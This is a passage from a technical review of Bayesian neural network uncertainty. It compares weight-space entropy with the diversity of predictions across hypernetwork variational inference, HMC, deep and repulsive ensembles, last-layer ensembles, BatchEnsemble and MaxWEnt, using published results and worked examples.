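NN-HyVI's networks are too far apart, about twice as far as prior draws even when only nearest neighbours are compared. If two prior draws are typically 27 apart, each lies about 19 from the origin. If two weight vectors are 53 apart, at least one must lie 26.5 or more from the origin, where the log density of the prior is about 350 nats lower than at a typical draw. An accurate estimate of the divergence would include this drop in log density, but the nearest-neighbour estimate mostly misses it, as in the Gaussian example of the previous section. NN-HyVI's high parameter entropy is therefore at least partly an artefact of the estimator, and variational inference on weights with an accurate KL divergence might not produce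 entropy nearly as high.

The approximation tested was badly calibrated against its own prior, which limits what we can learn from the experiment about weight-space inference in general. Weight entropy still fails as a measure of diversity, because the hypernetwork's predictors hardly differ, whatever caused its weights to spread so widely.

### Would more samples change the order?

HMC's middle ranking is less secure because a hypernetwork's samples lie on a surface of at most five dimensions, so they get closer together much faster than HMC's as their number grows. If the surface is smooth at this scale, increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000 would lower each hypernetwork's parameter entropy by about 690 nats. NN-HyVI would fall from 1,564 to about 880. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian in 751 dimensions, HMC would fall by only about 20, to around 950. HMC would overtake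 NN-HyVI at about 60,000 samples.

In predictor space, each hypernetwork would lose about 180 nats, leaving FuNN-HyVI well above HMC and NN-HyVI well below it. So the orders on Boston would no longer be exact opposites, even though the methods had not changed. The two hypernetworks would keep their order relative to each other in both spaces because they would lose the same amount.

The distance to the nearest neighbour also understates how widely a hypernetwork's samples are scattered. Among 1,000 draws of five-dimensional Gaussian noise, the nearest point is only about a fifth as far away as a typical one, but in 751 dimensions the two distances are nearly equal. If the FuNN-HyVI hypernetwork stretched its noise equally in all five directions, a nearest distance of 12 would correspond to a typical distance of about 55, more than twice HMC's. FuNN-HyVI would then have both the more widely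 scattered weights and the more varied predictions, despite its lower parameter entropy. The 55 is only illustrative, because a real hypernetwork curves and stretches the noise unevenly. The average distance between all pairs of sampled weight vectors would show which method's weights are more widely scattered, and it is much easier to estimate than entropy.

### Three methods and five data sets

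Pequignot and colleagues infer from these results that the two entropies are not directly related. The evidence for this looks strong at first. If the two orders were unrelated, an exact reversal of three methods would happen by chance one time in six, and five in a row one time in 7,776.

But NN-HyVI's training objective increases with the distances between weight vectors, which the parameter entropy estimate measures, and FuNN-HyVI's does the same for outputs. Unsurprisingly, each scores highest in its own space. With first place settled, only the order of the other two methods in each space can vary, and an exact reversal is one of the four possible outcomes. The five data sets are also not five independent tests of the reversal, since they all involve the same three methods with the same biases.

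The reversal also comes from comparing different kinds of distribution. To test whether parameter entropy is a useful guide in practice, one would more likely hold the method fixed and vary the entropy, for example by changing the weight on the KL term in NN-HyVI. Predictor entropy might well rise with parameter entropy in such a test, even though a hypernetwork trained in the other space has more of one and less of the other. Similarly, taller people are heavier on average, but one can easily pick three people for whom the order is reversed, especially by choosing the first for height and the second for weight.

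So the experiment establishes the narrower claim that a distribution can have very high parameter entropy but very similar predictors. The broader claim remains disputed. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2025) attributes the lack of varied predictions on unfamiliar inputs mainly to a lack of diversity among weights.

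### Closeness to the exact posterior

A good approximation should match the predictor entropy of the exact posterior rather than maximize it. If the HMC samples represent the posterior well, the target on Boston is −51 nats. NN-HyVI and FuNN-HyVI are about equally far from this target. NN-HyVI is 362 nats too low because its predictors agree too much, and FuNN-HyVI is 368 nats too high because its predictors disagree too much.

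FuNN-HyVI's excess may have the same cause as NN-HyVI's excess in parameter space, since both use the same estimator. The number of noise inputs also affects the comparison with HMC in both spaces, so neither gap is a precise measure of error.

Pequignot and colleagues estimated divergences between the HMC predictors and the hypernetworks' predictors. These estimates don't show which approximation is closer either, because they include the impossible negative values mentioned earlier.

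The overshoot is an error if the goal is to find the uncertainty that follows from a given prior and data set. But for flagging unfamiliar inputs, too much disagreement may be better than too little, as long as predictions near the training data remain accurate.

### Predictions away from the data

Pequignot and colleagues were mainly interested in such warnings. They compared histograms of the single-input entropies for held-out data and for out-of-distribution inputs. A useful method should give clearly higher entropies for the out-of-distribution inputs. If the distribution of predictions at an input keeps the same shape, an increase of 2.3 nats means that the predictions are spread ten times as widely. They concluded that the approximations learned in predictor space compared favourably with those learned in parameter space.

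However, the out-of-distribution inputs came from $\nu$, the same distribution that supplies the inputs for FuNN-HyVI's divergence. Real features are usually correlated and clustered, so nearly all of the 13-dimensional box that $\nu$ covers contains no data. Only about 1 in 8,000 uniform draws lands in the middle half of all 13 ranges. Most draws combine feature values that never occur together in real houses.

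As a result, the two terms of FuNN-HyVI's objective act mostly at different inputs. The likelihood fits the predictors to the targets at the training points, while the divergence keeps the predictors apart in the empty parts of the box. The test then measures how far apart they are in those same empty parts. Neither NN-HyVI nor HMC received such training. The comparison shows that FuNN-HyVI can be trained to make varied predictions in a chosen region, which is useful, but it doesn't show how FuNN-HyVI would do on other unfamiliar inputs, such as points outside the box or houses from a different city. A test with inputs that played no part in training would be much more informative.

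Results on ordinary held-out data were more mixed. Pequignot and colleagues reported the test error and the log predictive score, the average log probability that the model assigns to the true targets. FuNN-HyVI did worse in some of these comparisons. The log predictive score falls when predictions are too spread out or too narrow, but not by the same amount. Suppose a model's errors have a mean square of 0.1 and its predictive distribution is Gaussian. The score is −0.27 with the correct variance of 0.1, −0.59 if the variance is four times too large, and −1.07 if it is four times too small. A method that errs towards too much disagreement therefore loses less on this measure than one that errs towards too little.

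These scores come from inputs that resemble the training data, so they barely measure performance in the rest of the box. A method can score slightly worse on these inputs and still give better warnings elsewhere. That loss is certain for a user, but the gain depends on whether the unfamiliar inputs that turn up in practice are like those in $\nu$.

### The same divergence with independent weights

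Pequignot and colleagues also measured the divergence on predictors using a mean-field approximation in place of the hypernetwork. This combination performed poorly, so the family of distributions evidently matters as well as the space in which the divergence is measured.

The two-weight example from earlier shows one way this can happen. If $\nu$ covers the whole plane, the divergence is the same in both spaces, so training on predictors gives the same mean-field fit as training on weights. If $\nu$ covers only the line of training inputs, training on predictors gives each weight a variance of 0.01. That matches the exact posterior at (1, 1), but at (1, −1) it gives a standard deviation of 0.141, a tenth of the correct value. Compared with training on weights, this improves the predictions at familiar inputs but makes them more overconfident at unfamiliar ones.

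The hypernetwork generates all 751 weights from the same five random numbers, so it can coordinate them. For example, it can raise one weight and lower another by a matching amount, so that their effects cancel at the training points and add up elsewhere. FuNN-HyVI's results therefore depend on both a divergence that measures differences in output and a family of distributions that can produce those differences without worsening the fit.

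### An earlier hypernetwork that took the weights one at a time

*Implicit Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pawlowski, Brock and colleagues, 2017) had already trained hypernetworks with a nearest-neighbour estimate of the KL divergence on weights. Its method, Bayes by Hypernet, applies the estimator to each weight separately and adds up the results, whereas NN-HyVI applies it once to the whole weight vector. The paper used only five samples per estimate, on an image classifier with more than 400,000 weights. If the estimator were applied to the whole weight vector of that classifier, a 1% error in the distances would change the estimate by over 4,000 nats.

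They chose the separate estimates after a test on a mean-field Gaussian network, for which the exact divergence has a formula. They trained the network on the MNIST digits with the exact divergence and with three estimates of it, and then measured the entropy of its predictions on notMNIST, a set of images of letters. Their uncertainty score is an area under a cumulative curve. Subtracting it from one gives the average entropy as a share of the maximum:

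| How they computed the KL divergence | Test error on digits | Average entropy on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0.72% | 59% |
| Nearest neighbours, one weight at a time | 0.76% | 54% |
| Nearest neighbours, whole weight vector | 0.88% | 42% |
| Classifier that separates samples from prior draws | 0.97% | 5% |

The separate estimates came closest to the exact formula, but the test favoured them because the weights in a mean-field network are independent. With the independent prior used here, the total divergence is exactly the sum of the divergences for single weights. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* lists Bayes by Hypernet among the methods designed to capture correlations between weights, and Pawlowski and colleagues found that most of the first-layer weights they examined were correlated. When weights are correlated, the sum leaves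 out part of the divergence.

The error from this omission can be infinite. If a hypernetwork sets every weight equal to the same standard normal random number, each weight taken alone matches a standard normal prior exactly, so the sum of the separate divergences is zero. But all the networks lie on a single line in parameter space, so the true divergence is infinite. Pawlowski and colleagues tried a configuration fairly close to this, in which the hypernetworks for all the layers shared a single random number. Its average entropy on the letters was 46%. Giving each hypernetwork eight random numbers of its own raised this to 56% and lowered the test error from 0.73% to 0.64%. The predictions were more uncertain with more noise inputs, even though the sum of separate divergences does not measure whether the weights vary together.

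NN-HyVI accounts for this dependence by using whole weight vectors, but doing so introduces the high-dimensional bias. Neither version provides an accurate parameter-space divergence for a hypernetwork, so neither is a fully fair baseline for FuNN-HyVI.

The main MNIST comparison also separates a rich distribution over weights from uncertain predictions:

| Method | Test error on digits | Average entropy on letters |
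|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 0.80% | 29% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.49% | 35% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.47% | 42% |
| Multiplicative normalizing flows | 0.63% | 42% |
| Bayes by Hypernet | 0.56% | 52% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 0.72% | 59% |

Bayes by Hypernet learned distributions with several peaks and many correlations, but the mean-field Gaussian, which has neither, gave more uncertain predictions on the letters. It also gave more uncertain predictions on a second task, in which the networks trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and the other five served as outliers. The average entropy was 56% for the mean-field Gaussian and 49% for Bayes by Hypernet, with almost equal test errors. Pawlowski and colleagues questioned whether richer approximations always give better results.

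These percentages measure the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and only part of it comes from disagreement between networks. The single trained network reaches 29% on the letters without any such disagreement. The comparison also didn't include the entropy of the weights, so it can't be compared directly with the reversal on Boston Housing. It does show another form of the same difficulty, since a distribution over weights can have a more complicated shape without making the predictions any less certain.

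## Evidence from samplers and ensembles

The hypernetwork comparison relied on nearest-neighbour estimates in hundreds of dimensions, and the hypernetworks' samples lay on a surface of at most five dimensions. Studies of long HMC runs and ensembles of separately trained networks avoid both problems and use much larger networks, but none of them estimates the entropy of a distribution over weights. They compare weights by variance, distance or angle, so they test the related question of whether varied weights mean varied predictions.

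### Sampling chains that differ in weights but agree in predictions

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on image and text classifiers, using 512 specialized processors. For CIFAR-10, they used a 20-layer residual network and ran three chains (independent runs from different starting weights), keeping 240 samples from each. This took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

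To check whether the chains had sampled the same distribution, they used a standard diagnostic called $\hat R$ (R-hat). For any single quantity, such as one weight or one predicted probability, it estimates the ratio

$$\hat R\approx\frac{\text{variance of the samples from all chains together}}{\text{average variance within one chain}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that one chain varies as much as all of them combined, and a large ratio means that the chains are stuck in different places. For example, suppose one chain samples around a network with two hidden units whose incoming weights are near 2 and −2, and a second chain samples around the same network with the units in the opposite order. The first unit's weight is then near 2 in one chain and near −2 in the other. If its standard deviation within each chain is 0.1, its variance is 4.01 across both chains and 0.01 within each, so the ratio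 is about 400. The predictions are the same in both chains, so their ratio is 1.

The results followed this pattern, though less clearly. $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews. It was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, which means that the chains were sampling from different distributions over weights. The low values for the other weights are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because if each weight of a large network roughly keeps its prior distribution, as Kobialka and colleagues found, that distribution will be about the same in every chain even when the chains have found different functions.

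Izmailov and colleagues also compared the averaged predictions of each method with those of HMC. The table shows how often the two picked the same class:

| Compared with HMC | CIFAR-10 test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 72.0% |

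The chains' predictions agreed with each other more often than with those of any method that used less computation, but not always. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the same samples and found that accuracy differed between chains by up to 8% on some kinds of image corruption, much more than it varied within a chain. One chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption tested. So the chains had probably found somewhat different functions, and most of the difference did not show up on ordinary test images.

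These runs show that two distributions can differ in their weights and still give almost the same range of predictions. A comparison only in parameter space would have exaggerated the difference between the chains. The predictions were not uniform, since within a single chain the probability of the correct class for some images ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

### One training run and several

Deep ensembles offer a simpler comparison because each network comes from an ordinary training run. In *Deep Ensembles* (2019), Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan compared networks by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors and by the share of test images on which their predicted labels differed. On CIFAR-10, successive checkpoints from one run were similar on both measures. Networks trained from different random starting weights were less similar on both, with nearly perpendicular weight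 vectors and labels that differed much more often.

The two came apart when Fort and colleagues sampled weights around one trained solution. They moved in random directions, applied dropout, or fitted Gaussians to the weights from the last part of training. Some samples lay relatively far from the solution, but their predictions remained similar to it. The team then measured how much five networks' predicted probabilities diverged from their average on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that served as out-of-distribution inputs for CIFAR-10 networks:

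| Source of the five networks | Divergence of predictions |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| One training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian varying in five directions | 0.087 |
| Gaussian varying every weight independently | 0.034 |

The last two rows also allow a comparison of entropies, which Fort and colleagues did not make. The Gaussian in the last row varies every weight, so its entropy is finite. The other Gaussian is confined to five directions, so its entropy is minus infinity, yet its predictions diverge two and a half times as much. Adding a tiny amount of noise to every weight would make its entropy finite but still lower. Entropy and diversity of predictions therefore rank the two Gaussians in opposite orders, and this result doesn't depend on a hypernetwork or an estimate of entropy.

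Disagreement is only useful if the networks remain accurate, since random guesses also disagree. Fort and colleagues therefore worked out how much disagreement to expect at a given accuracy. If a reference network has accuracy $a^*$, another has accuracy $a$, and their errors are unrelated, then with $C$ classes the share of differing labels is

$$a(1-a^*)+a^*(1-a)+(1-a)(1-a^*)\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

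Two networks with accuracies of 90% and 85% on ten classes would disagree on about 23% of inputs if their errors were independent. If the second network instead made the first one's predictions with enough random changes to lose five points of accuracy, they would disagree on only 5.6%. Separately trained networks disagreed less than independent errors would predict, but they balanced accuracy and disagreement better than any of the methods that sampled around one solution. Their advantage grew with harder data sets and more powerful networks.

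The usual explanation for why predictions vary between training runs, which Gillis and Trappenberg still give in 2026, is that the runs settle in different modes, or regions of good solutions separated by barriers of high loss. These barriers appear on straight lines between solutions. Fort and colleagues also followed curved paths along which the loss stayed low, and found that predictions changed while accuracy stayed almost constant. Izmailov and colleagues reached a similar view from HMC. An HMC chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, but individual chains still sampled varied functions. Varied predictions therefore don't require isolated modes, although a method that stays close to one solution will miss much of the variety.

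These modes are also not all reordered copies of one network, because some of them give different labels. Reordered copies would give the same labels even if their weights were nearly perpendicular. For the same reason, symmetry cannot explain the separate peaks that Fisher and Marzouk found in 2025 in the predictions of some small networks.

This kind of variety barely raises the entropy over weights. Suppose an approximate posterior covers one mode, and we replace it with an equal mixture of five well-separated distributions of the same shape, each covering a different function. The entropy rises by $\ln5$, or 1.6 nats. In a network with 501 weights, widening every weight's standard deviation by 1% adds 5 nats. The five functions may disagree strongly on unfamiliar inputs, while the 1% change would hardly affect the predictions.

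### Pushing networks apart

An ordinary deep ensemble has nothing to stop its members from learning the same function. Particle methods train a set of networks together and add a force that pushes them apart. They also allow a direct comparison of the two spaces, because the force can act on either weights or outputs. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, update network $i$ by

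$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\varepsilon\left[\nabla\ln p(\theta_i\mid\mathcal D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{\theta_i}k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_jk(\theta_i,\theta_j)}\right],\qquad k(\theta_i,\theta_j)=e^{-\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2/h}.$$

The first term moves each network towards weights with higher posterior probability, as in ordinary training. The function $k$ is close to 1 for nearby weight vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, and $h$ sets the distance scale. Subtracting the gradient of $k$ moves each network away from its neighbours.

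This force is closely related to parameter entropy. The sum of small bumps of probability, one around each network, gives an estimate of the density $q$, and the second term is the resulting estimate of $-\nabla\ln q(\theta_i)$. Moving every network in that direction is the steepest way to raise the entropy of $q$. The whole update is therefore a step towards lower KL divergence from the posterior, with the force supplying the entropy term. The method would converge to the exact posterior with infinitely many networks, but the experiments used 20 to 100.

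To apply the force to outputs, let $f_i$ be the outputs of network $i$ on a batch of inputs and $J_i$ their derivatives with respect to the weights. The update becomes

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\varepsilon J_i^\top\left[\nabla_{f_i}\ln p(f_i\mid\mathcal D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{f_i}k(f_i,f_j)}{\sum_jk(f_i,f_j)}\right].$$

The bracket gives a desired change in the outputs, and $J_i^\top$ converts it into a change in the weights. This change is perpendicular to the directions in weight space that leave the batch outputs unchanged to first order. So this force, unlike the force on weights, cannot separate networks by moving them along those directions.

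Optimizing an ensemble over its outputs instead of its weights requires the gradient of a prior over outputs, which has no formula. *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* estimates it by drawing networks from the prior and fitting a Gaussian to their outputs. Each batch combines training inputs with others drawn from a smoothed version of the training distribution. The paper also warns that when the method is applied to weights, the networks can end up in different modes of the posterior but all compute the same function, in which case averaging over them is no better than using one of them.

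The paper tested this with 50 networks on 20 data points in two groups, using HMC as the reference. The version on outputs gave roughly the same uncertainty as HMC, while the version on weights greatly underestimated it. The underestimation worsened with larger networks, until all the weight-space methods produced nearly a single function. D'Angelo and Fortuin found the same in the gap between two clusters of training points.

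Their results on images were less one-sided. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The first AUROC below uses the entropy of the averaged class probabilities as the uncertainty score, and the second uses disagreement between networks. The last column is the disagreement on out-of-distribution inputs divided by that on familiar test images.

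| Training data and outliers | Force acts on | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement | Disagreement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | None | 0.958 | 0.975 | 6.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | Weights | 0.960 | 0.970 | 6.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | Outputs | 0.971 | 0.980 | 6.89 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | None | 0.843 | 0.736 | 1.67 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Weights | 0.838 | 0.735 | 1.66 |
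| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Outputs | 0.791 | 0.758 | 1.75 |

On both data sets, pushing weights apart left the disagreement ratio almost the same as in an ordinary ensemble, while pushing outputs apart raised it. But on CIFAR-10, pushing outputs apart also lowered accuracy by about a point compared with pushing weights apart, and made the entropy score a worse detector. This score is the entropy of the predicted classes, which includes each network's own uncertainty. The added disagreement evidently was not enough to offset the score's decline. D'Angelo and Fortuin did not measure the entropy of the weights.

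*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists later methods that apply the repulsive force to internal features or to the gradients of outputs with respect to inputs. *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024), a physics paper, switched the force from weights to outputs because networks with very different weights hardly repel each other in weight space, even if they compute the same function.

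### Perpendicular weights with similar predictions

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis and Spadon, 2026) provides the clearest recent test because it avoids most of the complications of deep networks. All members of an ensemble share one frozen network that turns an image into a vector of features, and each member adds only its own final linear layer. This takes far less computation than a deep ensemble, but the members tend to learn the same function. Since a linear layer has no hidden units, reordering and ReLU rescaling cannot explain any gap between the diversity of the members' weights and the diversity of their predictions.

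One way to make members' weights more diverse is to penalize the squared cosine between their weight vectors. Gillis and Spadon measured weight diversity as one minus the average absolute cosine, which is 0 for parallel vectors and 1 for perpendicular ones. With 32 members on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the penalty raised this measure from 0.037 to 0.981. On a stronger network, it rose from 0.038 to 0.970.

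Ensemble members with nearly perpendicular weight vectors can still make the same predictions if the features do not vary in some directions. Suppose each member's weight vector has a shared part and a private part ten times as long, with the private parts perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The cosine between any two members is then 1/101, so the diversity score is 0.99. If the private parts lie in directions in which the features do not vary, all the members make the same predictions up to a constant. This extends the earlier two-weight example to more dimensions. Gillis and Spadon did not check whether their members' weights differed in such directions.

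The alternative was a penalty on activations. Each member first turns the shared features into a short vector of its own, and a second layer turns that vector into class scores. If $Z$ contains the centred vectors of all $K$ members, each of length $D$, for $N$ inputs, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{KD}\left\|\frac1NZ^\top Z-I\right\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of squared differences between the covariance matrix and the identity matrix, divided by $KD$. It is zero when every activation has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Two members with identical activations therefore incur a penalty, however different their weights are.

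Gillis and Spadon compared both penalties with a deep ensemble, using ten members each on the small CIFAR-10 network. The training data contained five of the ten classes. The other five supplied the near outliers, and SVHN supplied the far ones:

| | Weight penalty | Activation penalty | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of predicted probabilities (× 10⁻³) | 0.05 | 9.3 | 22.1 |
| Calibration error | 0.135 | 0.090 | 0.035 |
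| AUROC, near outliers | 0.644 | 0.591 | 0.666 |
| AUROC, far outliers | 0.679 | 0.605 | 0.672 |

The standard deviation of the members' probabilities around their average was about 0.7 percentage points with the weight penalty, 10 with the activation penalty and 15 in the deep ensemble. The activation penalty recovered much of the missing diversity and some of the calibration but made detection worse. Gillis and Spadon attribute the worse detection to the small network's poor features.

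On two stronger networks, with 32 members, the activation penalty usually helped detection. In these tests, all ten CIFAR-10 classes counted as familiar, and the near outliers came from similar photographic data sets:

| Shared network | Outliers | AUROC, weight penalty | AUROC, activation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Near | 0.843 | 0.858 |
| ResNet-18 | Far | 0.892 | 0.912 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Near | 0.878 | 0.881 |
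| WideResNet-28-10 | Far | 0.922 | 0.946 |

The difference for near outliers on the WideResNet was within the noise. Calibration error fell from 0.044 to 0.008 on the ResNet but rose slightly on the WideResNet. A simple detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space still beat both ensembles on the ResNet, scoring 0.887 for near outliers and 0.934 for far ones.

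On the medium-sized network where weight diversity rose from 0.038 to 0.970, the weight penalty increased the near score from 0.746 to 0.771 and the far score from 0.845 to 0.869, compared with no penalty. Varied weights can thus bring some benefit, but these gains were far smaller than the rise in weight diversity.

In a further test, the ensemble members had the two-layer design, and the weight penalty acted on the first layer. On MNIST digits, the variance of predictions was 0.12 × 10⁻³, the same as without a penalty. The second layer had cancelled the differences between the members' first layers, much as Deutsch suspected later layers might cancel varied filters. The activation penalty raised the variance to 0.72 × 10⁻³ and the near score from 0.888 to 0.944.

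Even in function space, more diversity did not always improve outlier detection. As Gillis and Spadon strengthened the activation penalty on the ResNet, measured diversity kept rising, but detection scores peaked and then fell to 0.765 for near outliers and 0.833 for far ones.

### Comparing networks by their internal features

A compromise between comparing networks' weights and comparing their outputs is to compare their features. *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (Smerkous, Bai and Li, 2024) does this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two networks agree on which inputs are similar. For each layer, each network has a table of the similarity between the features of every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine between the two networks' tables after centring. Reordering a layer's units or rescaling all its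 features by the same factor does not change CKA, so two networks that differ only in these ways count as identical.

Minimizing CKA directly works poorly when two networks are nearly identical, because the cosine is almost flat near an angle of zero. Smerkous and colleagues instead treat the tables as points on a sphere that repel each other, with energy

$$\bigl(\arccos\mathrm{CKA}\bigr)^{-s},\qquad s>0,$$

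for each pair. The repulsion becomes very strong as the angle approaches zero.

In an ensemble of five small networks trained on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, the new term raised the AUROC for detecting images of clothing from 0.961 to 0.989, with disagreement as the score. For larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers and entropy as the score, it raised the AUROC only from 0.962 to 0.967. The gains were much larger when Smerkous and colleagues also trained on synthetic outliers, such as random lines and distorted images, and rewarded high entropy in the predictions for them. This brought the CIFAR-10 score to 0.999, but the improvement is not due to diversity alone, because the reward for entropy can make each network uncertain without making the networks disagree.

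On the digits, a hypernetwork without the extra terms had an AUROC of 0.46 with the entropy score and 0.65 with the disagreement score. Adding all the extra terms raised these to 0.98 and 0.78. The hypernetwork's predictions became very uncertain on clothing, but disagreement contributed much less to detection. A small regression test gives better evidence for the feature term itself. In that test, the plain hypernetwork collapsed to very similar weights, while the version with feature repulsion produced varied functions where data were sparse.

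### When weights and predictions agree

BatchEnsemble is a compact method whose members share most of their weights. Each layer has a common matrix $W$, and member $m$ multiplies it entry by entry with a matrix built from two short vectors:

$$W_m=W\circ r_ms_m^\top.$$

The vector $r_m$ rescales the rows of $W$ and $s_m$ rescales its columns. With ReLU units, this could easily vary the weights without varying the predictions, through the rescaling described earlier.

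Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that BatchEnsemble's members differed little in either weights or predictions. In a three-layer network with four members, trained on MNIST, the cosine between members' weights was about 1, and members almost never predicted different labels, even on shifted or out-of-distribution images. Members of a deep ensemble differed substantially on both measures. With larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, the divergence between members' predictions on SVHN was 0.010 for BatchEnsemble, 0.122 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.277 for a deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble detected the outliers about as well as a single network (AUROC 0.888 against 0.893), while the deep ensemble reached 0.924. BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and three to five times as much training, so these findings may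 not hold at that scale.

The two measures agree here partly because a network's outputs change continuously with its weights. Members with almost identical weights will therefore usually make almost identical predictions, unless the network is very sensitive to small differences in weights. However, different weights do not guarantee different predictions, as the last-layer ensembles show. Comparing weights can thus reveal that an ensemble has collapsed, but ruling out collapse requires comparing predictions.

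## When raising weight entropy does make predictions more diverse

De Mathelin and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to Pequignot and colleagues. They argue that most methods are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs because their weights vary too little. They therefore maximize weight entropy directly, while requiring the sampled networks to fit the training data. They call the method MaxWEnt, after the title of an earlier version of the paper, *Maximum Weight Entropy* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023).

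Their argument starts from the set of all networks that fit the training data acceptably. Any of these might be the best available predictor, so the uncertainty at a new input is the range of their predictions. Ordinary training reaches only part of this set because small starting weights, zero-centred Gaussian priors and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) all bias it against networks with large weights, even when those fit just as well.

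Tuning makes this worse, because people choose the settings that score best on validation data resembling the training data. With plenty of data, the epistemic uncertainty there is negligible compared with the noise, so two methods can score alike on validation data and differ enormously on other kinds of data. If a wide distribution lowers accuracy slightly, people who tune this way will reject it.

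### The objective and its link to the ELBO

MaxWEnt starts from an ordinary trained network, freezes its weights $\bar w$ as the mean of the distribution, and learns only a width $\phi_k$ for each weight:

$$w=\bar w+\phi\odot z,\qquad \min_\phi\;\mathbb E_z\bigl[\mathcal L(w)\bigr]-\lambda\sum_k\ln\phi_k^2 .$$

The entries of $z$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathcal L$ is the average training loss. The sum is the entropy of the weights up to constants, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

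Each training step draws a new $z$ and a batch of data, computes the loss of the perturbed network and adjusts the widths by gradient descent. The widths start near zero, so at first every sampled network is close to the original, which already works. Training keeps the latest widths only while the validation loss stays within two standard errors of the original network's. To judge a new input, the user draws perhaps 50 networks and measures how much their predictions disagree.

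This is variational inference with an unusual prior. If the prior is uniform over a bounded region of parameter space with volume $V$, its density is $1/V$ everywhere in the region, and the divergence from it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-H(q)+\ln V.$$

The ELBO is then the expected log likelihood plus the entropy, minus a constant. When $\mathcal L$ is the average negative log likelihood of $n$ examples, setting $\lambda=1/(2n)$ gives this objective. Under a Gaussian prior, widening a weight's distribution lowers the KL term only until its variance reaches the prior's, but the uniform prior sets no such limit inside the region.

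### Wide weights on weak features

The optimum has a simple formula for a linear predictor with squared error. Let $a_k^2$ be the mean square of feature $k$ over the training inputs. The perturbations are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms vanish and the expected loss is

$$\mathbb E[\mathcal L(w)]=\mathcal L(\bar w)+\sum_k a_k^2\phi_k^2 .$$

Subtracting $\lambda\ln\phi_k^2$ for each weight and setting the derivative with respect to $\phi_k^2$ to zero gives

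$$a_k^2-\frac{\lambda}{\phi_k^2}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \phi_k^2=\frac{\lambda}{a_k^2}.$$

If one feature is typically 1 and another typically 0.1, the weight on the second gets 100 times the variance. Each weight adds $\lambda$ to the training loss. But at a new input where both features equal 1, the second weight contributes 100 times as much variance to the prediction.

Independent widths don't account for features that are individually strong but nearly always move together. De Mathelin and colleagues therefore find the principal directions of the training inputs with a singular value decomposition (SVD) and learn one width for each. The optimal variance along direction $k$ is $\lambda/s_k^2$, where $s_k^2$ is the mean square of the inputs along that direction.

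The two-weight example shows the difference if the two sensors disagree slightly. Suppose that the mean square of the training inputs is 2 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.02 along (1, −1), with 99 observations and noise variance 2 as before. Setting $\lambda=2/99$ matches the ELBO and gives these values:

| | Independent widths | SVD widths |
|---|---|---|
| Added training loss | 0.040 | 0.040 |
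| Entropy over weights (nats) | −1.07 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation of predictions at (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation of predictions at (1, −1) | 0.20 | 1.42 |

At the same training loss, the distribution with more entropy gives seven times as much variation at the unfamiliar input. De Mathelin and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the SVD version has at least as much entropy as the independent version, although both add the same training loss. The proof uses Hadamard's inequality, which here implies that the product of the $s_k^2$ is at most the product of the $a_k^2$.

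### From one layer to many

In a deep network, the activations of one layer are the input features of the next. For independent widths and squared error, de Mathelin and colleagues derive

$$\phi_{jk}^2=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{b\,a_k^2}$$

for the weight from neuron $k$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. Here $a_k^2$ is the mean squared activation of neuron $k$ on the training data, $b$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance that the perturbations add to the weighted sum entering neuron $j$. Neurons that hardly respond to the training data thus get the widest outgoing weights. If an unfamiliar input activates such a neuron strongly, the sampled networks disagree, so the neuron works as a detector.

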